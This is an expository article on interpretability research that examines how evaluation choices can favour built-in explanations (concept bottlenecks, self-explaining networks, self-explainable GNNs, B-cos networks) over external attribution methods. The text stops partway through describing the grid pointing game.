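# Home-field advantage in interpretability evaluations: built-in explanations compared with external methods

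## Built-in and external explanations, and how a test can favour one of them

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained machine-learning model gets from an input to an output. Most of these models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, that nobody can understand just by reading them. Researchers take two broad approaches. Built-in methods, also called intrinsic, inherent or ante hoc, make an explanation part of the model's own computation, fixed by its architecture or training. External, or post hoc, methods apply a separate technique to a model that was trained without explanation in mind.

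*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes the different beliefs behind the two approaches. Supporters of built-in methods believe that people can explain only models designed to be explained. Supporters of external methods believe that people can also explain an ordinary "black box", a model too complicated to follow, even if this is very hard, and they expect black boxes to be more widely useful.

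Researchers publish scores for both built-in and external explanation methods, but each score depends on the model, the measure, the labels and the amount of tuning, and any of these may favour one method over the other. Home-field advantage is the part of a score difference that comes from such choices and would remain if the two methods were equally good. The problem affects work ranging from the self-explaining neural networks of 2018 to recent weight-sparse transformers, which are language models with nearly all their weights set to zero.

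### Two ways to explain a bird classifier

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network to tell 200 species of bird apart in photographs. Between the photograph and the species they put a layer of 112 units, one for each of 112 attributes such as wing colour or beak shape, and they trained each unit to match human labels for its attribute. This layer is a concept bottleneck: whatever the model uses to choose a species has to pass through it. The last step is a single linear layer, so the score of each species is a weighted sum of concept values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "red wing" has the value 0.9 and a weight of 2.0 for cardinals, while "long beak" has the value 0.1 and a weight of −1.0. The two concepts then add 1.8 and −0.1 to the cardinal score. Those products are the explanation, and they are exact, because the model adds up the same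 products to reach its answer. A user can also overwrite a concept value by hand and see whether the species changes. (In their other task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues put a small nonlinear network after the concepts, so the explanation there is no longer a plain sum.)

An ordinary network goes from photograph to species without any such layer. An attribution map explains it from outside by scoring how much each part of the image contributed to the output. Some methods cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. Others use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each pixel; "input times gradient", for example, multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. For a cardinal, the map might highlight the wing and head, but it would not show what information the network used from them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models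 for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

The line between built-in and external explanations is blurry. Sokol and Vogt (2023) note in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that a decision tree is transparent, but a very large one is unreadable until a program extracts the few rules that matter. Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that users need some explanation of the coefficients even in a linear regression, and that researchers can therefore judge both kinds of explanation by the same criteria, which any contest between them requires.

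### Faithfulness, probes and sparse autoencoders

Most of these comparisons are meant to measure faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, if a network classifies a photo of a bird by relying on the branch, a map that highlights the bird and ignores the branch is plausible but unfaithful, and its plausibility makes it more misleading.

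The true reasoning process isn't available for comparison, so tests work indirectly, often by altering the input. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divide an image into 16 patches, blank out one at a time and record how far the network's score for the target class drops. They then sum the attribution map's values within each patch and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the drops. A correlation of 1 means that the map puts the patches in exactly the right order of importance, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Before testing, they fine-tune every network on a mix of whole images and images with one patch missing, because otherwise a drop might only reflect the network's lack of training on incomplete images. The test is still a proxy because it removes only one patch at a time and so cannot detect when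 two patches matter only in combination.

A linear probe serves a narrower purpose. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, written h. To find out whether a layer carries information about some concept, a researcher collects inputs with labels for that concept and fits a simple classifier to the activations:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w and b are the probe's own learned numbers, σ squeezes the result into a probability, and the network itself stays untouched. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. It does not show that the network uses it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, press this point hard: a perfectly accurate probe is compatible with a network that ignores the feature altogether. (They work at Guide Labs, a company that develops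 language models with built-in explanations, so they have a side in the argument.)

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, dispenses with the labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations of a larger one as a sum of a few entries from a big dictionary. It has two halves:

encoder: z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)  
decoder: ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z, in which ReLU sets every negative number to zero. The decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original. A standard training objective is to minimise

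‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the amount lost in encoding and decoding. The right-hand term penalises large totals in z, which makes z sparse by pushing most of its entries to zero. A larger λ makes z sparser but worsens the reconstruction. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest entries of z. Each entry of the dictionary, with its activation on a given input, is a latent. Researchers hope that every latent stands for one recognisable thing, which a person can name after looking at the inputs that activate it most.

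An SAE is external to the language model it explains. The model was trained before the SAE existed and runs just as well without it. Even so, SAEs often have a home-field advantage, because many of the usual tests require a dictionary, such as those that measure reconstruction error at a given sparsity or how easily a reader can name a latent. A linear probe has no dictionary, so these tests cannot be used to evaluate it.

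### The argument for building explanations in

Rudin argues that an external explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model's computation perfectly would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original. If the explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are. Even when the outputs agree, the explanation may compute them differently from the model. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. Rudin therefore recommends using models that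 provide their own explanations. For predicting re-arrest, a list of three rules that uses only age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Their example is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight some words in a text more heavily than others. Researchers had treated attention weights as an explanation because they are part of the computation, until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want built-in explanations to face the same tests as external ones. Because any explanation simplifies, they also want faithfulness judged by degree, for particular models and inputs.

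I find no way to make Rudin's logic do more than it does, one might say, but it does less than its admirers need.

The argument shows that an external explanation of a complicated model leaves something out, but a built-in explanation can leave things out too. In the bird classifier, the sum from concepts to species is exact, but the network that turns pixels into "red wing" is as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs acknowledge this, describing inherent interpretability as a guarantee for particular questions about a model, not for every neuron in it. Explaining a model after training also doesn't always distort it. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a plot showing how the output changes as one feature varies. An outside program produces the plot, but it is accurate for the part of the model's behaviour it covers. Choosing between built-in and external explanations therefore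 depends on testing them fairly.

### Six sources of home-field advantage

If the built-in method runs on its own network and the external method on an ordinary one, the test compares the networks as much as the methods. Hesse and colleagues applied the same external methods to several image classifiers and got very different scores. Compared with the widely used ResNet-50, scores were higher on VGG-16, an older design, and lower on ViT-B/16, a transformer. Scores also fell as ResNets got deeper. Removing batch normalisation, a rescaling step between layers, raised the score of every method examined. The methods kept roughly the same order across architectures, which suggests that some networks are easier to explain whichever method is used.

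A measure can favour one side when it matches that side's training objective. Self-explaining neural networks, for instance, are trained with a penalty for unstable explanations and then evaluated on stability. A model's design can have the same effect without any special training. BagNet, an image classifier that adds up evidence from small image windows, scored 0.797 on the patch test, far above everything else. Blanking out a patch removes roughly the evidence that BagNet's map assigns to it, so the test and the architecture share an assumption. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) reports that its built-in method is more faithful than LIME and Grad-CAM, two external attribution methods, but it defines faithfulness as how well the generated concepts predict the class, and LIME and Grad-CAM are not designed to generate concepts.

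Sometimes people credit an explanation with faithfulness without measuring it, because it is part of the model. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) states that built-in explanations are more accurate than external ones because of how the models are constructed. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) observes that researchers treat some model classes, especially regressions and decision trees, as explainable by axiom. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show why that is risky. They put concept layers on top of frozen image networks and trained a final classifier on the concepts, so the concept layers were part of the computation. Layers made of random numbers gave about the same accuracy as layers of the same size with real concepts. With enough random mixtures of the network's activations, the final classifier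 can in effect recover the original activations and ignore the concept names. On synthetic pictures of simple shapes, one model whose concepts came from an automatic labeller classified almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced its final classifier with the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 4%, compared with 3% for random guessing.

A test can also favour one side by using concepts or labels which that side supplied. In the bird experiment, the test counts errors on 112 attributes, and the bottleneck network had been trained on those same attributes throughout. The ordinary network had not, so the probe had to recover them from activations that had formed for another purpose. Koh and colleagues reasonably conclude that training on concepts helps if one knows which concepts matter. The result gives weaker support to the different claim that reading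 a bottleneck is a better technique than probing. Jacovi and Goldberg would go further and keep human labels out of faithfulness tests entirely, because labels reflect what people think the model should do.

A method looks better when it is compared with a weak alternative. Rudin raises this problem for interpretable models, asking whether it is fair to compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. External methods can be put at a similar disadvantage. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages gradients along a path from a neutral image to the real one. In tests on ResNet-50 by Hesse and colleagues, it scored 0.255 when the neutral image was uniform and 0.196 when it was all zeros. Adding a smoothing step to the zero version lowered its score to 0.049. A built-in method with a score of 0.314 beats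 the best of these versions by 0.06 and the worst by 0.27, so researchers who report only one of them can choose the margin.

Finally, a test can favour one kind of explanation when the systems being compared differ in accuracy, computing power or labelled data. BagNet classified 68.4% of the test images correctly after fine-tuning, against 76.9% for ResNet-50, and across the networks in that study the best attribution score tended to fall as accuracy rose. A model that does less may score better because there is less to explain. The accuracy gap was smaller for the bird classifiers. The best bottleneck version got 19.9% of species wrong and the standard network 17.5%, even though the bottleneck had the benefit of the attribute labels.

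### Separating the method from the model

One can at least take the model's share out of a score difference by arithmetic. Call the built-in method B and its own model M1, the external method E and the ordinary model M0, and let S be a score for which higher is better. Papers tend to report S(B,M1) − S(E,M0). Running the external method on the built-in model as well gives a third score, and then

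S(B,M1) − S(E,M0) = [S(B,M1) − S(E,M1)] + [S(E,M1) − S(E,M0)]

The difference between the scores of B and E on the same model, M1, is the effect of the method, while the difference between E's scores on M1 and M0 is the effect of the model. The scores below are invented as an illustration.

| | Built-in model M1 | Ordinary model M0 |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in method B | 0.80 | usually empty |
| External method E | 0.74 | 0.50 |

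The headline gap is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The method accounts for 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06 of it, and the model for the other 0.24. Someone who can choose a model without losing accuracy has good reason to prefer one that is easier to explain. But this is a reason to adopt M1, which benefits E almost as much as B. The remaining 0.06 may not be due entirely to the method either, since the subtraction doesn't correct for a biased measure, borrowed labels or a badly tuned competing method.

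The external method can usually be scored on the built-in model (M1) too, but that score is often not reported. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language, points out that external methods often work on built-in models, and that agreement between the two can help to validate both. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues report an average concept error of 0.53 for the bottleneck model and 0.68 for a linear probe on a standard model, but they report no probe on the bottleneck model. If the concept layer is a linear function of the layer before it, as is usual, a probe on that earlier layer could copy its weights and match its error. Nearly all of the 0.15 difference would then probably come from the model and its training, and almost none from the method of reading it.

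The cell for B on M0 is empty for a more basic reason: an ordinary network has no concept layer to read. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) shows how to add one to any network by mapping its activations onto concepts and predicting from those. But because the predictions now go through the concepts, the result is a different model from M0.

B-cos networks are a partial exception. These image classifiers weaken a unit's response when its input and weights point in different directions, by an amount that depends on a number B. Their built-in explanation is a matrix W(x) that gives exactly the output when multiplied by the input x. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) shows that an ordinary network can be rewritten as a B-cos network with B = 1 and its bias terms kept, without changing what it computes, but the explanations are then poor. Improving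 them requires raising B and removing the biases, which changes the function and calls for fine-tuning, so the network being explained is again no longer M0.

When B is left at 1, though, W(x) is just the network's gradient, and each pixel's contribution is input times gradient, an external method that Hesse and colleagues tested. It scored 0.07 on an ordinary ResNet-50, while the B-cos version of the same network scored 0.314 with its built-in explanation. If that reading is right, much the same explanation method is among the worst on one network and better than every external method on the other, and the main difference between the two cases is the network.

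## Self-explaining networks and the stability test they were trained to pass

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) set out to make a deep network as readable as a linear regression. They compared the explanations from their self-explaining neural network (SENN) with those of seven external methods. SENN's explanations were far more stable, meaning that similar inputs got similar explanations. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had trained SENN for stability, using a penalty based on the same definition of stability as the test.

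### How a SENN computes its explanation

Like the last step of the bird classifier, a linear regression is a weighted sum with fixed weights. A SENN keeps the sum but lets neural networks compute both the weights and the values they multiply:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The concept encoder h turns the input x into a short list of k concept values. The relevance network θ takes the same input and gives each concept a weight for each class. The model multiplies each concept value by its weight for a class and adds the products to get that class's score. The concept values and their weights are the explanation.

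Nobody labels the concepts in advance. For images, the encoder learns to compress each picture into a few concept values from which a decoder can rebuild it. A person then interprets each concept by looking at the training images that activate it most. In a SENN for handwritten digits, one concept responded to diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s, and another to stylised 2s. For tabular data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola skipped the encoder and set h(x) = x, so the concepts are the original columns.

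Weights that vary with the input make a SENN about as powerful as any deep network, but they can also make the explanation meaningless. Take the function f(x) = x², with a single input. It has the form θ(x)·x if θ(x) = x. At x = 3 the explanation then gives a coefficient of 3, although the output is really changing at a rate of 6. To make the weights behave like true local coefficients, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty to the training objective:

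‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and Jₕ(x) is a table of the rates at which each concept changes with each input. If the weights were constant, the chain rule would make the two terms equal. In the example the penalty is 6 − 3 = 3. The product rule shows what it measures in general:

∇f = Σ θᵢ∇hᵢ + Σ hᵢ∇θᵢ

The first sum is θᵀJₕ, so the penalty is the size of the second sum, which is the part of the output's change that comes from changes in the weights. Training can shrink it most simply by keeping the weights steady across neighbouring inputs. λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to classification error.

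### The tests of faithfulness and stability

The comparison used the MNIST handwritten digits, several small tabular datasets from the UCI repository, and the COMPAS data on re-arrest. Three of the external methods treat the network as a black box. LIME fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on random variations of an input, SHAP estimates each feature's average contribution across many combinations of features, and occlusion covers parts of the input. The other four are saliency maps (which show the gradient), gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the layers.

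Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured faithfulness much as the patch test for image classifiers does, by correlating relevance scores with the drops in probability after removing single features. They compared SENN with LIME and SHAP on the UCI data. In a SENN they can remove a feature by setting its weight to zero, which they consider more reliable than blacking out pixels in an ordinary network. This method is cleaner, but it subtracts θᵢhᵢ from the output, the same term the explanation lists, so a good correlation follows largely from the arithmetic. The test doesn't measure how the relevance network would have responded if the feature had really been absent.

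The stability test looks for the nearby input x′ that changes the explanation most:

L̂(x) = max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

A low value means a stable explanation. For the external methods, the attribution scores replace θ and the raw input replaces h. On this measure SENN beat all the other methods "consistently and substantially".

Both the penalty and L̂ go back to one condition in the paper's definition of a self-explaining model. Around every input x₀ there must be some number L such that

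‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

The penalty is a version of this condition that can be used in training, and L̂ estimates the smallest L that satisfies the condition. The external methods had no comparable preparation for the test.

In the same paper, a SENN trained without the stability penalty (λ = 0) had the same architecture and still computed its predictions from its explanations, but small changes to a digit produced "highly variable, sometimes contradictory" explanations. Setting λ to just 0.0002 made them steadier. SENN's stability therefore came from the penalty, and without it the built-in explanations had much the same problem as the external ones.

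The measure also favours explanations that consist of coefficients. If the model is linear, f(x) = w·x, SENN's explanation is w, which never changes, so L̂ = 0. Gradient times input gives each feature's contribution, wᵢxᵢ, which changes with x, and its L̂ equals the largest coefficient in absolute value. Both explanations are correct. Integrated Gradients and SHAP also report contributions, so the measure penalises them for a property unrelated to fragility. On MNIST the denominators also differ, because SENN's is a distance between concept values and the others' is a distance between pixels. The denominators match on the UCI and COMPAS data, where h(x) = x.

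### An unnamed network and an uneven search

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola list architectures only for SENN. They describe the network behind the external explanations of digits as "a CNN" (convolutional neural network). They do not specify which model LIME and SHAP explained on the tabular data. Most likely, the external methods explained ordinary networks trained without the penalty.

The stability of an explanation can depend a good deal on the model being explained. In a companion paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), the same two researchers tested LIME and SHAP on a synthetic dataset with two features. Both methods gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but erratic ones of a two-layer neural network. Later theory supports this finding. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a stability guarantee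 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, and for a variant of LIME. The bound on how fast the explanation can change is proportional to the model's steepest gradient. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) derives similar guarantees for SHAP and other explainers from the smoothness of the model being explained.

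For tabular data, the penalty reduces to ‖∇f − θ‖. If training has pushed this close to zero, the network's gradient is nearly the same as θ, so an external method that computed the gradient of the SENN itself would have produced nearly the built-in explanation. Its stability should then be similar too, at least for changes large enough to outweigh the remaining difference. SENN's lead over the plain gradient would therefore come almost entirely from the model rather than the method of explaining it.

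The search for the worst case probably tested SENN more severely than the external methods. L̂ is a maximum, so a weak search that misses the worst inputs makes an explanation look more stable than it is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could use gradients to search for SENN's worst case. For the external methods they used Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial using earlier results, with only 40 evaluations for LIME and 200 for each of the others. With more evaluations, the external methods might have scored even worse. LIME and SHAP, however, were at a disadvantage because each explanation used 100 random samples by default. Two runs on the same input can therefore disagree, and L̂ amplifies that noise by dividing it by a small distance. More samples would have reduced the noise.

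### A stable explanation can still mislead

A SENN explanation has two parts, the concepts and their weights, and the stability test scores only the weights. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the concepts. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then made small changes to a picture of a 9 until its concept values resembled those of a 2. The network still classified it as a 9, and the weights hardly changed. Measured by concept values, altered test images were typically closer to some image of a different digit than unaltered images were to their nearest neighbour of the same digit.

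L̂ cannot detect this, because a jump in the concept values enlarges its denominator and so improves the score. Zheng and colleagues found a plainer case in PrototypeDL, a network that explains a digit by its distance from learned examples called prototypes. Its weights are constants, so L̂ is a perfect zero for every input. Yet after an attack, the prototype closest to a picture of a 2 was a 0, while the network still classified the picture as a 2. Zheng and colleagues did not attack any external methods, so their results don't show that SENN does worse than LIME or saliency maps. They do mean that SENN's lead on L̂ covers only the weights, which are half of the explanation.

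There are still good reasons to train networks to be stable. In the x² example, the weight without the penalty did not correctly describe how the output responds to the input, whereas a SENN with a small penalty gives weights that do. A SENN trained with the penalty also gave consistent explanations for the scores of two people in the COMPAS data whose records differ only in race. Training for a desired property is as legitimate as training a classifier to be accurate. In the original experiments, the penalty lowered accuracy on MNIST only slightly, from 99.11% without it to 98.7% at the strongest setting, and accuracy on other data often rose. However, a reproduction project, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, found that the model rarely produced good explanations and that stability reduced performance more than the original paper reported.

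But stability is a poor stand-in for correctness. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and LPI on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough for the correct explanation to be known. LIME appeared to be both the least stable and the most accurate of the three. So although SENN's result is good evidence that a penalty can make a network's own coefficients stable, it is weak evidence that built-in explanations are better than external ones.

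### Graph networks against random subgraphs

Researchers have made an even stronger claim for networks that process graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network (GNN) gives each node a list of numbers, repeatedly mixes in the lists of neighbouring nodes, and combines the results into a prediction, such as whether the molecule causes mutations. External explainers look for the subgraph, or part of the graph, that was responsible for a prediction. Self-explainable GNNs produce a subgraph themselves, which in theory is faithful by design.

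As a control, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, drew a random subgraph of the same size as each explanation and scored both. They tested four networks. GISST learns an importance score for every edge and is penalised for using many edges. ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, PIGNN+P and PIGNN+T, classify a graph by its similarity to learned prototypes. Two of the four datasets contain real molecules. MUTAG has 188, labelled by whether they cause mutations, and BBBP has 2,039, labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier. The other two, Ba2Motif and BaMS, are synthetic, with labels that depend on small shapes, or motifs, planted in random graphs.

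Their main measure, unfaithfulness, compares the network's prediction for the whole graph G with its prediction for the explanation E alone:

Unf = 1 − exp(−KL(p(G) ‖ p(E)))

Here p is the list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are. In an invented example, the network gives the two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for a whole molecule, and 0.6 and 0.4 for the explanation alone. KL is then about 0.23 and unfaithfulness is about 0.20, where zero is ideal.

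Two further measures are based on whether the predicted label is correct. Fidelity minus is the share of graphs for which the prediction switches between correct and incorrect when the network is given only the explanation, so a low value means the explanation is sufficient. Fidelity plus is the share for which it switches when the network is given everything except the explanation, so a high value means the explanation is necessary.

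The table gives average unfaithfulness over five runs, first for the network's explanation and then for a random subgraph.

| | GISST | PIGNN+P | PIGNN+T | ProtGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.27 |
| MUTAG | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Ba2Motif | 0.13 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.03 / 0.08 | excluded |
| BaMS | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.13 / 0.30 | excluded |

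Christiansen and colleagues excluded ProtGNN from the synthetic datasets because it classified them poorly. The explanation beats the random subgraph in nine of the fourteen comparisons, ties in two and loses in three. PIGNN+P's explanations are clearly better than random on BBBP but worse than random on Ba2Motif, even though it classified Ba2Motif perfectly. Its fidelity plus on Ba2Motif was 0.01, so it still got about 99% of the labels right with the supposedly important part of the graph deleted.

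ProtGNN's score on MUTAG shows why the control is needed. Its explanations have an unfaithfulness of 0.00, the best possible score, but so do random subgraphs, because the network's probabilities barely change whichever piece of the molecule it gets. The explanations still did better than random subgraphs on fidelity minus, scoring 0.10 against 0.18.

According to the paper's text, GISST does 45% worse than random on BaMS, but in the table it does slightly better than random on BaMS and worse on BBBP (0.22 against 0.15). The BBBP gap is uncertain because GISST's score there had a standard deviation of 0.15 across runs. The MUTAG results are also noisy, with only about 19 molecules in each test set. The data are too limited to rank the four networks, but a design that guaranteed faithfulness shouldn't do worse than random subgraphs.

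### How information gets around the explanation

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that a prototype network's explanation may be faithful at one level but not at another. ProtGNN computes its class scores from similarities to prototypes, so "this molecule resembles prototype 3" describes the last step exactly. A chemist, however, wants to know which atoms mattered. Translating a similarity back into nodes and edges is usually inexact, because different subgraphs can match the same prototype. Each node's embedding also contains information from its neighbours, so atoms outside the highlighted part may have contributed to the match, and deleting them can make it disappear.

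Networks that select a subgraph and then classify it can still use information from outside that subgraph. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, point out that many of these networks reduce the weight of irrelevant edges without removing them, and that some combine information from all the nodes at the end, including those outside the explanation. They tried several repairs, scoring faithfulness by combining sufficiency and necessity on a scale of 0 to 100. When GSAT, a popular network of this type, combined only the nodes in the explanation, its faithfulness on BBBP rose from 27 to 33. Setting irrelevant edges to exactly zero raised the faithfulness of RAGE, another such network, from 33 to 46 on the same data, but the same repair cut GSAT's accuracy on a synthetic dataset from 92% to 53%.

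The ranking of networks also depended on how the experimenters altered the graph. GSAT trailed a network called LECI by 78 to 81 on sufficiency when they could swap in parts of other graphs, and led by 84 to 82 when they only deleted edges. One common measure of necessity gave almost the same score to explanations made of the top 30% of edges and the top 90%. (Azzolin and colleagues also cite the 2023 experiment as evidence that these networks seem more faithful to random subgraphs than to their own explanations, which is stronger than its mixed table supports.)

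As with SENN, the training objective determines which tests these networks are likely to pass. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) analyse networks that classify perfectly and make a yes-or-no choice about each edge. They prove that, for several popular designs, the training loss is lowest exactly when the explanation is the smallest subgraph that gets the same label. If the task is to detect a motif, that subgraph is the motif, which is what a user wants. But if the task is to detect whether a graph has any edges, a single edge is a complete explanation by this standard. Deleting that edge doesn't change the label if there are others, so its necessity is zero. Many papers on explaining GNNs assume that labels depend on motifs, which is the kind of task where the objective works best.

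The objective also allows explanations that have nothing to do with the network's reasons. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them*, give an example in which the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, both irrelevant to the task. The part of the network that selects the explanation can count the red and blue nodes, then highlight the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to read the highlighted node's colour. Accuracy is perfect, but the explanation is a single node and leaves out the red and blue nodes that decided the answer. The usual sufficiency test can fail to detect this. If one deletes everything except the green node, red and blue are tied at zero, so the network highlights green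 again and the prediction stays the same.

Azzolin and colleagues deliberately trained three types of network to give irrelevant explanations, mostly with little or no loss of accuracy, and then checked whether existing measures would reject them. Some measures rejected almost none on certain datasets. Their own test measures the largest change in prediction across many graphs between the bare explanation and the full input. It rejected about half or more of the explanations in every case. The test is deliberately strict and may reject some faithful explanations because the altered graphs differ from those the network was trained on.

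The problem also arose without sabotage. On MNIST digits converted to graphs, a normally trained network called SMGNN highlighted background pixels, and the new test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. It rejected only 2.4% of the explanations from GSAT, which highlighted the digit itself. On a dataset of sentences, the test rejected none of GSAT's explanations, but GSAT had highlighted the whole graph.

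Another check is to feed an explanation back into the network and see whether it selects the same edges again. According to *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), existing self-explainable GNNs often select different edges the second time, although most of the differences involve unimportant edges. Researchers have begun to train networks for this consistency, which may improve the explanations but also gives the networks the same advantage on a consistency test that SENN had on stability.

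### Self-explainable GNNs against external explainers

None of these experiments shows that external explainers do better on graphs. In direct comparisons, built-in and external methods often explain different networks. For example, *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) compares a new self-explainable GNN with GLGExplainer, an external method that explains separately trained networks. The scores measure how much a model's output changes when the important subgraphs are removed or when only they are kept, and that change again depends partly on the network.

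*Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI* (2024) benchmarks eight external and five self-explainable methods. It avoids this problem by not comparing the two groups on patterns specific to a model, since the external methods all explain the same trained networks, while each self-explainable method trains a new one.

*B-cos GNNs* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It applies the B-cos design to graphs and compares the built-in explanations with Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer, an external method that searches for the edges that matter most to a prediction. The external methods explain an ordinary network with the same depth, width and way of combining nodes, so a difference in size can't account for the result. The comparison also includes a GSAT model retrained on the same type of network. But the layers still differ, and separating their effect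 from that of the explanation method would require running Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer on the B-cos network too.

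## B-cos image classifiers and the test of locating the right picture in a grid

The B-cos design behind those graph networks began in image classification. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) rebuilt standard classifiers so that one simple explanation would work well on them. They ran the external methods on both the rebuilt networks and ordinary ones, which few papers in this literature do. Their follow-up paper reports all three scores needed to separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

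### From one unit to one linear map

A unit in an ordinary network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The same sum can also be written as

w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w)

where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x, and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the sum by an extra power of the cosine:

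B-cos(x) = ŵ·x × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

With B = 1 the extra factor disappears. The ImageNet classifiers use B = 2. For the input x = (3, 4), which has length 5, weights of (1, 0) give a plain sum of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so the B-cos unit outputs 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Weights of (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the input, give a cosine of 1 and an output of 5. A unit can reach its maximum output, the length of its input, only if its weights line up with that input. Training that rewards large outputs therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they detect.

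For any one image, the cosine factors are just numbers, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying by several matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by a single one:

f(x) = W_L … W₂W₁x = W(x)x

W(x) changes with each image but always reproduces the output exactly. This requires a network without bias terms, the constants that ordinary layers add, so Böhle and colleagues removed them. Multiplying the row of W(x) for "goldfinch" by the image, pixel by pixel, gives each pixel's contribution, and the map of these contributions is the built-in explanation. The contributions add up to the goldfinch logit, the class score before the network converts it to a probability.

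B-cos explanations are exact, but input times gradient is just as exact for an ordinary ReLU network without biases, and people usually find those maps hard to read. Raising B adds the alignment that distinguishes B-cos. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 made the maps better at locating objects but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. The 2022 networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size.

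### The grid pointing game

Nobody knows in advance which pixels of a photograph a classifier uses. The grid pointing game gets around this by tiling images of different classes into one large picture, usually three by three. The experimenter asks for an explanation of one class's logit and calculates

score = positive attribution in the right cell ÷ positive attribution in the whole grid

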